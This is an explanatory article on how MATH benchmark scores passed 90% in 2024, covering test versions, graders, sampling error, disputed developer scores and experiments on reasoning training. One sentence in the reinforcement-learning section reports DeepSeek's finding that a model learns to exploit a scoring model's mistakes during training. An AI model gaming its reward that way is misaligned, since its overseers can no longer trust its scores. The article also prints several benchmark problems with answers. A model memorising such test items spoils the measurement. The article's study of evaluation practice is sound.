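# How scores on the MATH benchmark passed 90% in 2024, and what reasoning models changed

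## The MATH test and how it is scored

MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, each with a short final answer that a program can check. When a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2021, the best language model (a system trained to continue text) solved about 7% of the test problems. By the end of 2024, the best models solved more than 90%. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", in September 2024, and accounts of that year often claim together that the score passed 90%, that reasoning training caused this, and that progress sped up. The first claim can be true without the other two, but all three rely on the same scores, which depend on what the test asks and how people mark it.

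### The problems and the first scores

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took their problems from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, which look for the best young mathematicians in the United States. They set aside 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems span seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each also carries a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, often sit at level 1, and AIME problems sit at level 5. One of the gentler examples gives Tom a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different groups of two he can choose. (Seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed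 colours.)

The best score in the 2021 paper was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had extra training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without that extra training, scored 5.2%. Even on level 1, the GPT-2 model scored only about 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the 2021 trend and estimated that, through size alone, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3. They wrote that "Scaling is not currently solving MATH" and expected large gains to need new algorithms.

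Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students an hour to solve 20 randomly chosen test problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and the others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the students who got 18, or 90%, was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With only 20 problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The medallist's two misses were arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. A model that scores 90% has therefore matched an expert working quickly without a calculator, which is a good deal less than matching what the expert could do with more time.

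### Three versions of the test

A "MATH score" can refer to any of three sets of problems. The first is the full test set of 5,000.

The second, MATH-500, came out of another project. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong. They worried that their models would overfit the 7,500 training problems, learning their quirks instead of the general skill, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set. They kept the other 500, picked uniformly at random, for testing. The mix of subjects and levels in the 500 resembles that of the full set. Most scores developers have published since late 2024 are on these 500. The other 4,500 are now in a public training set, so the full test is no longer a fair measure of any model trained on that set.

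Vals AI, a company that tests models, also publishes a ranking called *MATH 500*, but it says it sampled the 500 problems itself, so its set may differ from Lightman's.

MATH Level 5, the third version, keeps only the 1,324 test problems at the top difficulty level. The research group Epoch AI chose it because models still had room to improve on it and it costs less to run than all 5,000 problems.

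### Working, reasoning and time

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. In 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues had their best model write a full solution first, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They guessed that early mistakes led to more mistakes later in the solution. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues treated step-by-step solutions as the normal way for a language model to do mathematics.

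A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, describes how the model learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are trained with rewards based on checkable answers. If a model tries a problem eight times and two of its answers match the key, those two attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes attempts like the two above the average more likely and attempts like the other six less likely. Problems in the style of MATH suit this training well because their answers are short.

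Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. It can go into one longer chain of thought or into many attempts at the same problem. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as test-time compute increased, but using more of it also makes answers slower and more expensive. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put o1's price at $60 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $10 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, and its wait for the first token at about 30 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds.

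### Grading an answer

To grade a response, a program first finds the final answer in the model's text. That answer is then checked to see whether it equals the one in the key.

For the second step, Epoch AI runs three graders. String match compares the two answers as text after some tidying, so that two ways of typing the same fraction count as one. Symbolic equivalence uses algebra software, which can recognise 5/2 and 2.5 as the same number. The third grader is another language model, and Epoch AI uses its results for most of its charts. The original 2021 grader was a string match with extra rules that ignored spaces, made units optional, and accepted 0.5 for 1/2.

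Strict rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones, though error rates vary a lot with the software and its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such a checker would give a model that is right 95% of the time a score of about 85%. In the same study, a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

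The first step, finding the answer, causes at least as much trouble. Under the 2021 convention, the model puts its answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. Other testers want a set phrase, and Epoch AI gives no points unless the response has an answer in the form "ANSWER: …". Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models used to require a fixed closing sentence. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models on the Level 5 problems with a better checker, the average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models nearly tripled, because they usually boxed their answers and the old program couldn't read boxed answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one unchanged batch of answers to GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, scored from 54.6% to 90.4% depending only on which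 of three rules picked out the final number.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) breaks down a gain of 34.8 points on MATH between two versions of a multilingual model. The earlier version boxed its answer 55.2% of the time and the later one 91.6%. Among boxed answers, accuracy barely moved, from 91.1% to 92.6%. About 33 of the 34.8 points therefore came from boxing more answers. Nobody regraded the unboxed answers, so it is unknown whether the model got better at mathematics or only at formatting its answers.

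There is no consistently lenient grader to standardise on. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) marked the same MATH-500 answers with a standard grader and with Math-Verify, the checker that Hugging Face had adopted and that had raised scores on its leaderboard. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, so their figures are higher than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.2% with the standard grader but only 89.4% with Math-Verify, so the choice of grader determined whether it passed 90%.

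### One problem, worked

Vals AI publishes a wrong answer in full, and it shows what marking by final answer leaves out. The task is to compute

1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°.

The model starts well. Since cos 10° = sin 80°, all three terms have the form 1/sin²θ, and 1/sin²θ = 1 + cot²θ. The sum is therefore

3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°.

This is correct. The model then evaluates the three squares as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, also correct to within rounding, but gives their sum as "approximately 8" when it is 8.998. The exact total is 9, so the answer is 12, but the model boxed 11.

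The 9 is exact. Tripling 20°, 40° or 80° gives an angle whose tangent squared is 3. By the triple-angle formula, the squared cotangents of the three original angles are therefore the roots of 3y³ − 27y² + 33y − 1 = 0, and these roots sum to 27/3 = 9.

A MATH score counts only correct final answers, so the model gets zero for this, the same as for a blank page. The olympiad medallist lost two problems to this kind of slip. Hendrycks and colleagues also print a GPT-2 solution that reaches the right minimum value, 8, through inequalities that make no sense, and it earns full marks.

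### One attempt or many

The simplest score to report is pass@1, the share of problems a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Testers sometimes average pass@1 over several attempts per problem to reduce random variation.

In majority voting, the model answers the same problem many times, say 64, and only the most common answer counts. This helps when correct answers match and wrong ones vary. According to a reinforcement-learning course at Stanford (2026), voting raised the MATH score of Minerva, a 2022 Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3%, though the benefit flattened out before 100 samples.

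Best-of-N also samples many answers, but a second model scores each one and the highest-scoring answer is used. It can outperform majority voting because it can select a correct answer that appears only rarely. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used this method to reach 78.2% on their 500 problems, choosing from up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. That figure is not directly comparable with later single-attempt scores.

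The same model's score can vary widely with the number of attempts it gets and how its final answer is chosen. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per question, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model picked from 1,000 attempts.

### Sampling error

Even with the same grader and method, a score on 500 problems is an estimate, since another 500 problems of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for a score p on n problems is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). On 500 problems, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points either way for a score of 95%, and about 2.6 for a score of 90%.

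| Version | Problems | Margin at 90% | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,000 | ±0.8 | ±0.6 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1,324 | ±1.6 | ±1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | ±2.6 | ±1.9 |

A model that scores 91% on MATH-500 has not clearly passed 90%. By this formula, it would need to score between 92% and 93% for the whole margin of error to be above 90%. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't fix this, because it reduces the random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from which 500 problems are in the set. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than the margins suggest, since both are tested on the same problems.

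Small differences between the very top scores are not a reliable way to rank models. In January 2026 the three leading models on Vals AI's list scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, and on a test of 500 problems, 0.2 points is a single problem. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the test, which it calls saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models.

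## Scores reported and re-measured, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, developers often included MATH in the table of test scores they published when announcing a new model. The list below follows these announcements. "MATH" in the fourth column means that the source doesn't specify a subset, in which case the score is usually for the full 5,000 problems.

| Date | Model | Score | Test set | Attempts per problem |
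|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 76.6% | MATH | 1 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, maths-specialised (Google) | 80.6% | MATH | 1 |
| May 2024 | The same model | 91.1% | MATH | 256, best one chosen |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 71.1% | MATH | 1 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 85.5% | MATH-500 | 1 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 90.0% | MATH-500 | 1 |
| Sept 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 94.8% | MATH-500 | 1 |
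| Sept 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version (Google) | 86.5% | MATH | not stated |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 77.1% (outside test) | MATH-500 | 1 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 90.2% | MATH-500 | not stated |
| Later table | o1 (OpenAI) | 96.4% | MATH-500 | 1 |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 97.9% | MATH-500 | 1 |
| Apr 2025 | o3-high (OpenAI) | 98.1% | MATH-500 | 1 |
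| Apr 2025 | o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 98.2% | MATH-500 | 1 |

OpenAI's later figures come from *simple-evals*, a public code library where the company updated a table of scores until July 2025. The suffix "high" means the model ran at its longest reasoning setting. Some of these scores cannot come from one pass over 500 problems (97.9% of 500 is 489.5), so OpenAI must have averaged several passes.

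Three rows have weaker sources. *HARP* (2024), a paper that introduced a harder set of competition problems, lists 86.5% as the developer's own figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro but doesn't date the version. Earlier versions had reported scores of 58.5% and 67.7%, so the 86.5% is almost certainly for the September version. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured the October Claude score, which Dataconomy reported in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct ’24)*. The DeepSeek-V3 score comes from CodeSOTA's *MATH*, a compiled ranking that credits it to DeepSeek. The ranking lists the score under the full test, though DeepSeek's figure is for MATH-500, and mistakenly attributes o1's 94.8% to o1-preview.

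### Who passed 90% first

Google passed 90% on MATH in May 2024, if many attempts at each problem count. Zafar, in *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You At Hard Math*, quotes the company's results for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained specially for mathematics. The model scored 80.6% with one attempt per problem, and 91.1% when Google sampled 256 solutions to each problem and selected one.

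Google called this result on par with a human expert, which is generous, since the olympiad medallist who scored 90% in 2021 gave only one answer to each problem. The single-attempt score was still impressive for the time. A year earlier, Lightman and colleagues had needed best-of-N selection to get within three points of it.

OpenAI reported the first single-attempt score above 90% on 12 September 2024. Its o1 model scored 94.8%, which is clear of 90% even after allowing for sampling error, but the public could not yet use it. The models OpenAI released that day were o1-mini, which scored exactly 90% (450 of 500 problems), and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 85.5%.

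DeepSeek-V3 may have been the first model to pass 90% without being a reasoning model in the sense of o1. DeepSeek reported a score of 90.2% by the end of 2024, but Vals AI measured the same model at 80.4%.

### GPT-4o's two scores

When OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, it gave GPT-4o a single-attempt score of 60.3%. Four months earlier, the company had published a score of 76.6% for a model of the same name. Using the earlier score reduces o1's lead from 34.5 points to 18.2, and o1-preview's from 25.2 points to 8.9.

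The change of test set is unlikely to explain the gap. In its announcement of o1-mini on the same day, OpenAI (2024) labelled the 60.3% as a MATH-500 score, while its earlier GPT-4o scores came from the older, larger set. Lightman and colleagues picked the 500 problems at random, so a model that solves 76.6% of the full test should score within about four points of that on MATH-500, but this score is 16 points lower.

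A weaker version of GPT-4o doesn't explain the low MATH score in the o1-mini announcement either. OpenAI's later table in *simple-evals* lists MATH scores of 76.6% for the May 2024 version, 75.9% for August and 68.5% for November, but the November version did not exist when OpenAI announced o1. GPT-4o's other scores in the announcement look normal. It got 88.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 90.2% on HumanEval, a coding test. Both exactly match the later table's entries for the August version.

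That suggests the cause was something in how OpenAI ran MATH this time, such as the prompt, the required answer format or the grader, but this is a guess. The regraded leaderboards showed that formatting alone can move a score by 16 points or more. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy in either announcement, and the 60.3% is missing from its later table, although the company carried over the September scores for o1-preview and o1-mini unchanged.

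The higher baseline for GPT-4o is the better one to use. Vals AI measured the August version of GPT-4o at 75.2%, within a point of OpenAI's later figure, and o1 at 90.4%. The 15.2-point lead on that test is a large improvement, but less than half the lead implied by the o1 announcement.

### Outside tests

Developers choose their own prompts and graders, so their scores are hard to compare. Vals AI and Epoch AI each tested many models using one procedure. Vals AI used its own sample of 500 problems and gave every model the same prompt, with one worked example. Epoch AI used the Level 5 problems, also with a single prompt.

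| Model and version | Developer's score | Vals AI, 500 problems | Epoch AI, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 76.6% | – | 48% |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | 75.9% | 75.2% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 71.1% | – | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | – | 72.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | – | – | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Sept 2024) | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67% |
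| DeepSeek-V2.5 (Sept 2024) | – | – | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Sept 2024) | – | – | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 90.2% | 80.4% | – |
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | 85.5% | – | 68% |
| o1-mini (Sept 2024) | 90.0% | – | 81% |
| o1 | 96.4% | 90.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | – | 92.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | – | 96.4% | – |

(Vals AI lists its Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as "Latest", which is presumably the October version. Qwen2.5-72B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

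The most surprising result in the table is that the September Gemini, which was not a reasoning model, scored 67% on the hardest problems, against 68% for o1-preview. The sampling margin is about 2.5 points either way, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. The scores the companies themselves reported were also close, at 86.5% for Gemini and 85.5% for o1-preview. Gemini's score on the hardest problems had risen from 36% to 67% in the seven months since the February version. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, went from 23% in May to 58% in September.

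Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that a Gemini model grades the answers for its charts. This is unlikely to have biased Epoch AI's figure in Gemini's favour, because the grader only checks whether a final answer matches the key. Vals AI, whose parser follows fixed rules, also placed the September Gemini well above GPT-4o.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model, tied with the early reasoning model o1-preview on MATH but was well behind it on harder problems. On *HARP*, whose problems also come from competitions, o1-preview solved 68.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%. On the hardest of HARP's six levels, o1-preview solved 21.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.6%, and o1-mini 41.1%.

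o1-mini had no such rival in 2024. Its 81% on Level 5 was 13 points above o1-preview and 14 above Gemini, even though OpenAI sold it as the small, cheap member of the family. OpenAI had specialised it in science and mathematics before the reasoning training began, so its lead over general-purpose models is not a clean measure of what reasoning training adds.

Epoch AI has since published higher scores for some of these models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists the two Sonnets at 52% and 57%, the September Gemini at 70%, and an OpenAI model dated 12 September 2024 at 89%. The OpenAI model is evidently o1-mini, judging by its score on a science test. The increases range from three to eight points, and Epoch AI gives no reason for them on the page. The four models stay in the same order, but the changes show that even a single tester's scores can shift by several points.

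By December 2024 ordinary models were close to o1 on Vals AI's test. Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 89.0%, solving seven fewer problems than o1. A "thinking" version of the same model scored lower, at 84.6%. In 2025 several models passed 90% with their thinking mode switched off, including Claude Opus 4.1 at 93.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, scored 91.6% with thinking on but only 76.8% with it off. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because a model with thinking switched off still keeps what it learned in training.

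### Why Vals AI scored o1 lower

Vals AI reported 90.4% for o1, six points below the 96.4% in OpenAI's later table. Both scores are above 90%, but Vals AI's is above it by only 0.4 points.

The choice of problems could explain part of the difference. Vals AI drew its own set of 500, which it described as "diverse". Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since scores on two random sets of 500 would differ by more than about three points only one time in twenty. A deliberately harder selection would have lowered other models' scores too, but GPT-4o's August score hardly changed.

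In fact Vals AI was not stricter across the board. Comparing its list with *simple-evals* shows OpenAI's reasoning models losing points and many of its ordinary models gaining them:

| OpenAI model | OpenAI's score | Vals AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 90.4% | −6.0 |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 91.8% | −5.5 |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 94.2% | −3.3 |
| o3 | 97.8% | 94.6% | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | 75.9% | 75.2% | −0.7 |
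| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | 68.5% | 74.0% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 87.2% | +5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 62.3% | 80.2% | +17.9 |

By OpenAI's figures, o1 leads GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from April 2025, by 14.3 points. By Vals AI's, it leads by 3.2.

The prompt may account for the gains. Vals AI showed each model a solved example with the answer in a box, while OpenAI preferred short instructions without examples. A small model such as GPT-4.1 nano could well lose marks for formatting without an example to copy. Vals AI's prompt also asked models to answer "clearly and concisely", which might have lowered the reasoning models' scores, though there is no direct evidence of that.

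The parser is a more likely cause of the losses. Vals AI took the parser's code from the grader that came with Lightman and colleagues' step-labelled solutions. Rule-based checkers like this one reject some right answers, which lowers a score most when nearly every answer is right. Munjal and colleagues found that changing only the grader moved another model's score by almost as much.

A second outside test supports the idea that Vals AI's procedure lowered the top scores. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, which uses the standard 500 problems, lists GPT-5 at 99.4% and o3 at 99.2%, compared with 96.0% and 94.6% on Vals AI's version. Strong models scored roughly three to five points lower on Vals AI's version, and o1 probably lost a similar amount.

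The rest may come from how long o1 was allowed to reason. OpenAI ran the September version at its maximum setting, and Vals AI does not state which setting it used. The effect is probably modest, because in OpenAI's table, going from low to high effort adds 2.1 points for o3-mini, 1.2 for o3 and 2.0 for o4-mini.

The 90.4% score is probably too low for o1, whose true single-attempt score on MATH-500 is likely in the mid-nineties. The problems, the prompt and the parser all differed, and finding out how much each contributed would require regrading Vals AI's stored answers with another checker.

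### Retirement of the test

OpenAI had lost interest in MATH before most of these measurements were made. In its September 2024 announcement of o1, it wrote that recent frontier models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that the tests were "no longer effective at differentiating models". It emphasized the AIME instead, where GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

This was slightly premature for the field as a whole, since Epoch AI's Level 5 scores that autumn still ranged from 53% for the new Claude to 81% for o1-mini. But it was accurate for OpenAI's next models. The high-effort versions of o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini scored within 0.3 points of each other, a gap of one or two problems. Level 5, the hardest tier, has since become saturated too, and the best score on Epoch AI's site is 98%.

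Outside testers took longer than the labs to stop using MATH. Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500 from its combined index in August 2025 and added the 2025 AIME, which it removed in January 2026. Vals AI last updated its MATH-500 ranking in January 2026 and has archived it.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can limit how high scores go, because a model that solves a problem correctly loses the mark if the key is wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025), a paper on symbolic mathematics tests, puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematics benchmarks at up to 5–10%. One of its examples comes from OlympiadBench, another competition set, where the right answer is ½√x. A stray comma in the key split it into two items, "½, √x", so an automatic checker would reject the correct expression.

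*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks, including two sets of school mathematics problems. In one of these problems, Jake brings six balloons to the park and buys three more there. The correct answer for how many he brought is six, but the answer key lists nine.

Neither paper gives an error count for MATH, and the general rate of 5–10% cannot hold for MATH-500. If that share of its answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 90–95%, but Artificial Analysis measured a score of 99.4%. That leaves room for about three wrong answers in 500, assuming the models worked out their answers. MATH has been public since 2021, however, and Vals AI raises the possibility that models saw the test problems in training. A model that had memorised the answer key would be marked correct even where the key is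 wrong.

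## Experiments on why scores rose

The main possible reasons that MATH scores rose are memorised test problems, test-time compute, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in all three, so separating the causes takes experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1, so nearly all of these experiments use other models, often much smaller ones.

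### Test-time compute

The most direct experiment keeps the model fixed and gives it more attempts at each problem. Lightman and colleagues had one model, built on GPT-4, write many solutions to each problem and compared three ways of choosing among them. Majority voting did worst. A scoring model trained only on whether final answers were correct did slightly better. A scoring model trained on human labels for each step did best, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. This step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying its estimates of the chance that each step was correct, so one step at 50% halved the score.

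That scoring model produced the 78.2% score from 2023, and it regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the underlying model solved only a few percent of the time. The three methods ranked in the same order on questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the training data. With 100 solutions per question, the step-by-step scorer got 72.9%, the final-answer scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

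Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether the same computation would do more good in a bigger model. They gave extra test-time compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. To make the comparison fair, both had to use the same total compute. The larger model costs 14 times as much to pretrain and 14 times as much per token it writes, and the small model can spend the savings on its answers. Its allowance, as a multiple of its normal answering compute, is

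14 + 3 × 13 / R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it read in pretraining. For a lightly used model with R = 0.16, the allowance is about 258 times the normal amount. For a heavily used one with R = 22, it is only about 16 times.

Snell and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into five difficulty bands by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Extra test-time compute generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems, especially when R was low. The larger model usually won on hard problems or when R was high. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, because the model almost never wrote a correct solution for the selector to pick.

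Later work found larger effects. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1. A separate scoring model guided the small models, so each result is for a pair of models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models and found that no single method was best, although the best achievable score for each type of model kept rising with compute.

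Reasoning models mostly use their extra compute on one long chain of thought. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested this approach with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model that scored 84.0% on MATH-500. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from a "thinking" version of Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then controlled how long the model reasoned. To stop it early, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, which made the model give its best answer so far. To make it continue, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it recounted and got three.

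| Version of the model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0% | 26.7% |
| After 1,000 worked solutions | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| With length control as well | 93.0% | 56.7% |

With length control, the model solved two more problems on each test. On MATH-500, the gain seems to have come from cutting off working that was stuck in a loop, since adding "Wait" twice left the score at 93.0%. On the AIME, the benefit levelled off after about six extensions. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers until they fitted under a length limit, tighter limits gave higher accuracy, probably because the model writes more when it has gone wrong and has to backtrack.

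Most of the gain on MATH-500 therefore came from the 1,000 examples. Only 53.6% of them reached the right answer, so the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. Muennighoff and colleagues think pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason at length and the examples activated it. So a model can pass 90% without itself undergoing reinforcement learning on reasoning, though this one was trained to imitate a Google reasoning model.

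For o1 itself, the main public evidence is in OpenAI's announcement, which plots accuracy on the AIME against training compute and test-time compute on a logarithmic scale. In each plot, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points with every doubling of compute. If a doubling adds 5 points, for example, going from 50% to 70% takes four doublings, or 16 times the compute.

Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74% with a single attempt to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, but this step also used a different selection method, so the extra compute doesn't account for all of the second gain.

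OpenAI also tried voting over 64 attempts with GPT-4o, but its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below o1's score on a single attempt. Spending more compute on voting would not have brought GPT-4o to o1's level, so o1's training must have changed how well it uses compute.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the most detailed public account of such training. Its cleanest experiment produced the model R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained, and gave it no worked examples to imitate.

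At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Besides the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer, an attempt could earn a further reward for laying out the response in the required format. Each attempt's reward was then compared with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, leaving aside the format reward. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training favours or discourages an attempt, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

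DeepSeek did not use scoring models like Lightman's for this, because it had found that a model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes during long training.

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on length, but its reasoning grew steadily longer during training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. R1-Zero's improvement therefore came from training and test-time compute together, and its scores don't show how much each would have added alone.

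Over the whole training run, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems (levels 1 to 3) soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 problems climbed from about 55% to about 90%.

These gains overstate what reasoning training adds to a finished product, because they are measured from a raw base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The released DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison. DeepSeek trained it from the same base as R1-Zero, but more conventionally, with worked examples and some reinforcement learning. The full R1 model combined R1-Zero's method with worked examples and further rounds of training.

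| Test, single attempt | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |

R1-Zero scores only 5.7 points higher than V3 on MATH-500, although that cuts the error rate by more than half, and 38.7 points higher on the AIME. By DeepSeek's figures, reasoning training was not needed to reach 90% on MATH, and its effect is much clearer on harder problems. Vals AI's lower scores allow for a larger effect on MATH, with V3 at 80.4% and R1 at 92.2%.

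### New ability or better reliability

A higher single-attempt score can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more often solves problems it used to get right occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

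In a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, so its average single-attempt score is 26%. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B, which raises the average to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will solve only A.

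Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared several Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, using MATH-500 and five other mathematics tests. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

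With hundreds of attempts, a model will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the working for problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME it had one for 5 of 6, which is reassuring but a very small sample. They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its scores at every number of attempts, so that kind of training does seem to add something new.

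Some evidence suggests that training can improve more than reliability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the model then beat its own earlier best of 16 attempts, though Llama-3.1-8B did not do the same. Greater reliability alone would not easily explain Qwen's result, but Yue's base models pulled ahead at hundreds of attempts, far more than 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reaches the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues, for training that introduces problems in a planned order.

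The disagreement may stem from differences in how much training the models got, and on what data. Most of the mathematics models in Yue's main comparison trained only on GSM8K and the MATH training problems, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. They did not run this comparison on o1 or the full R1. DeepSeek partly agrees with them, having concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

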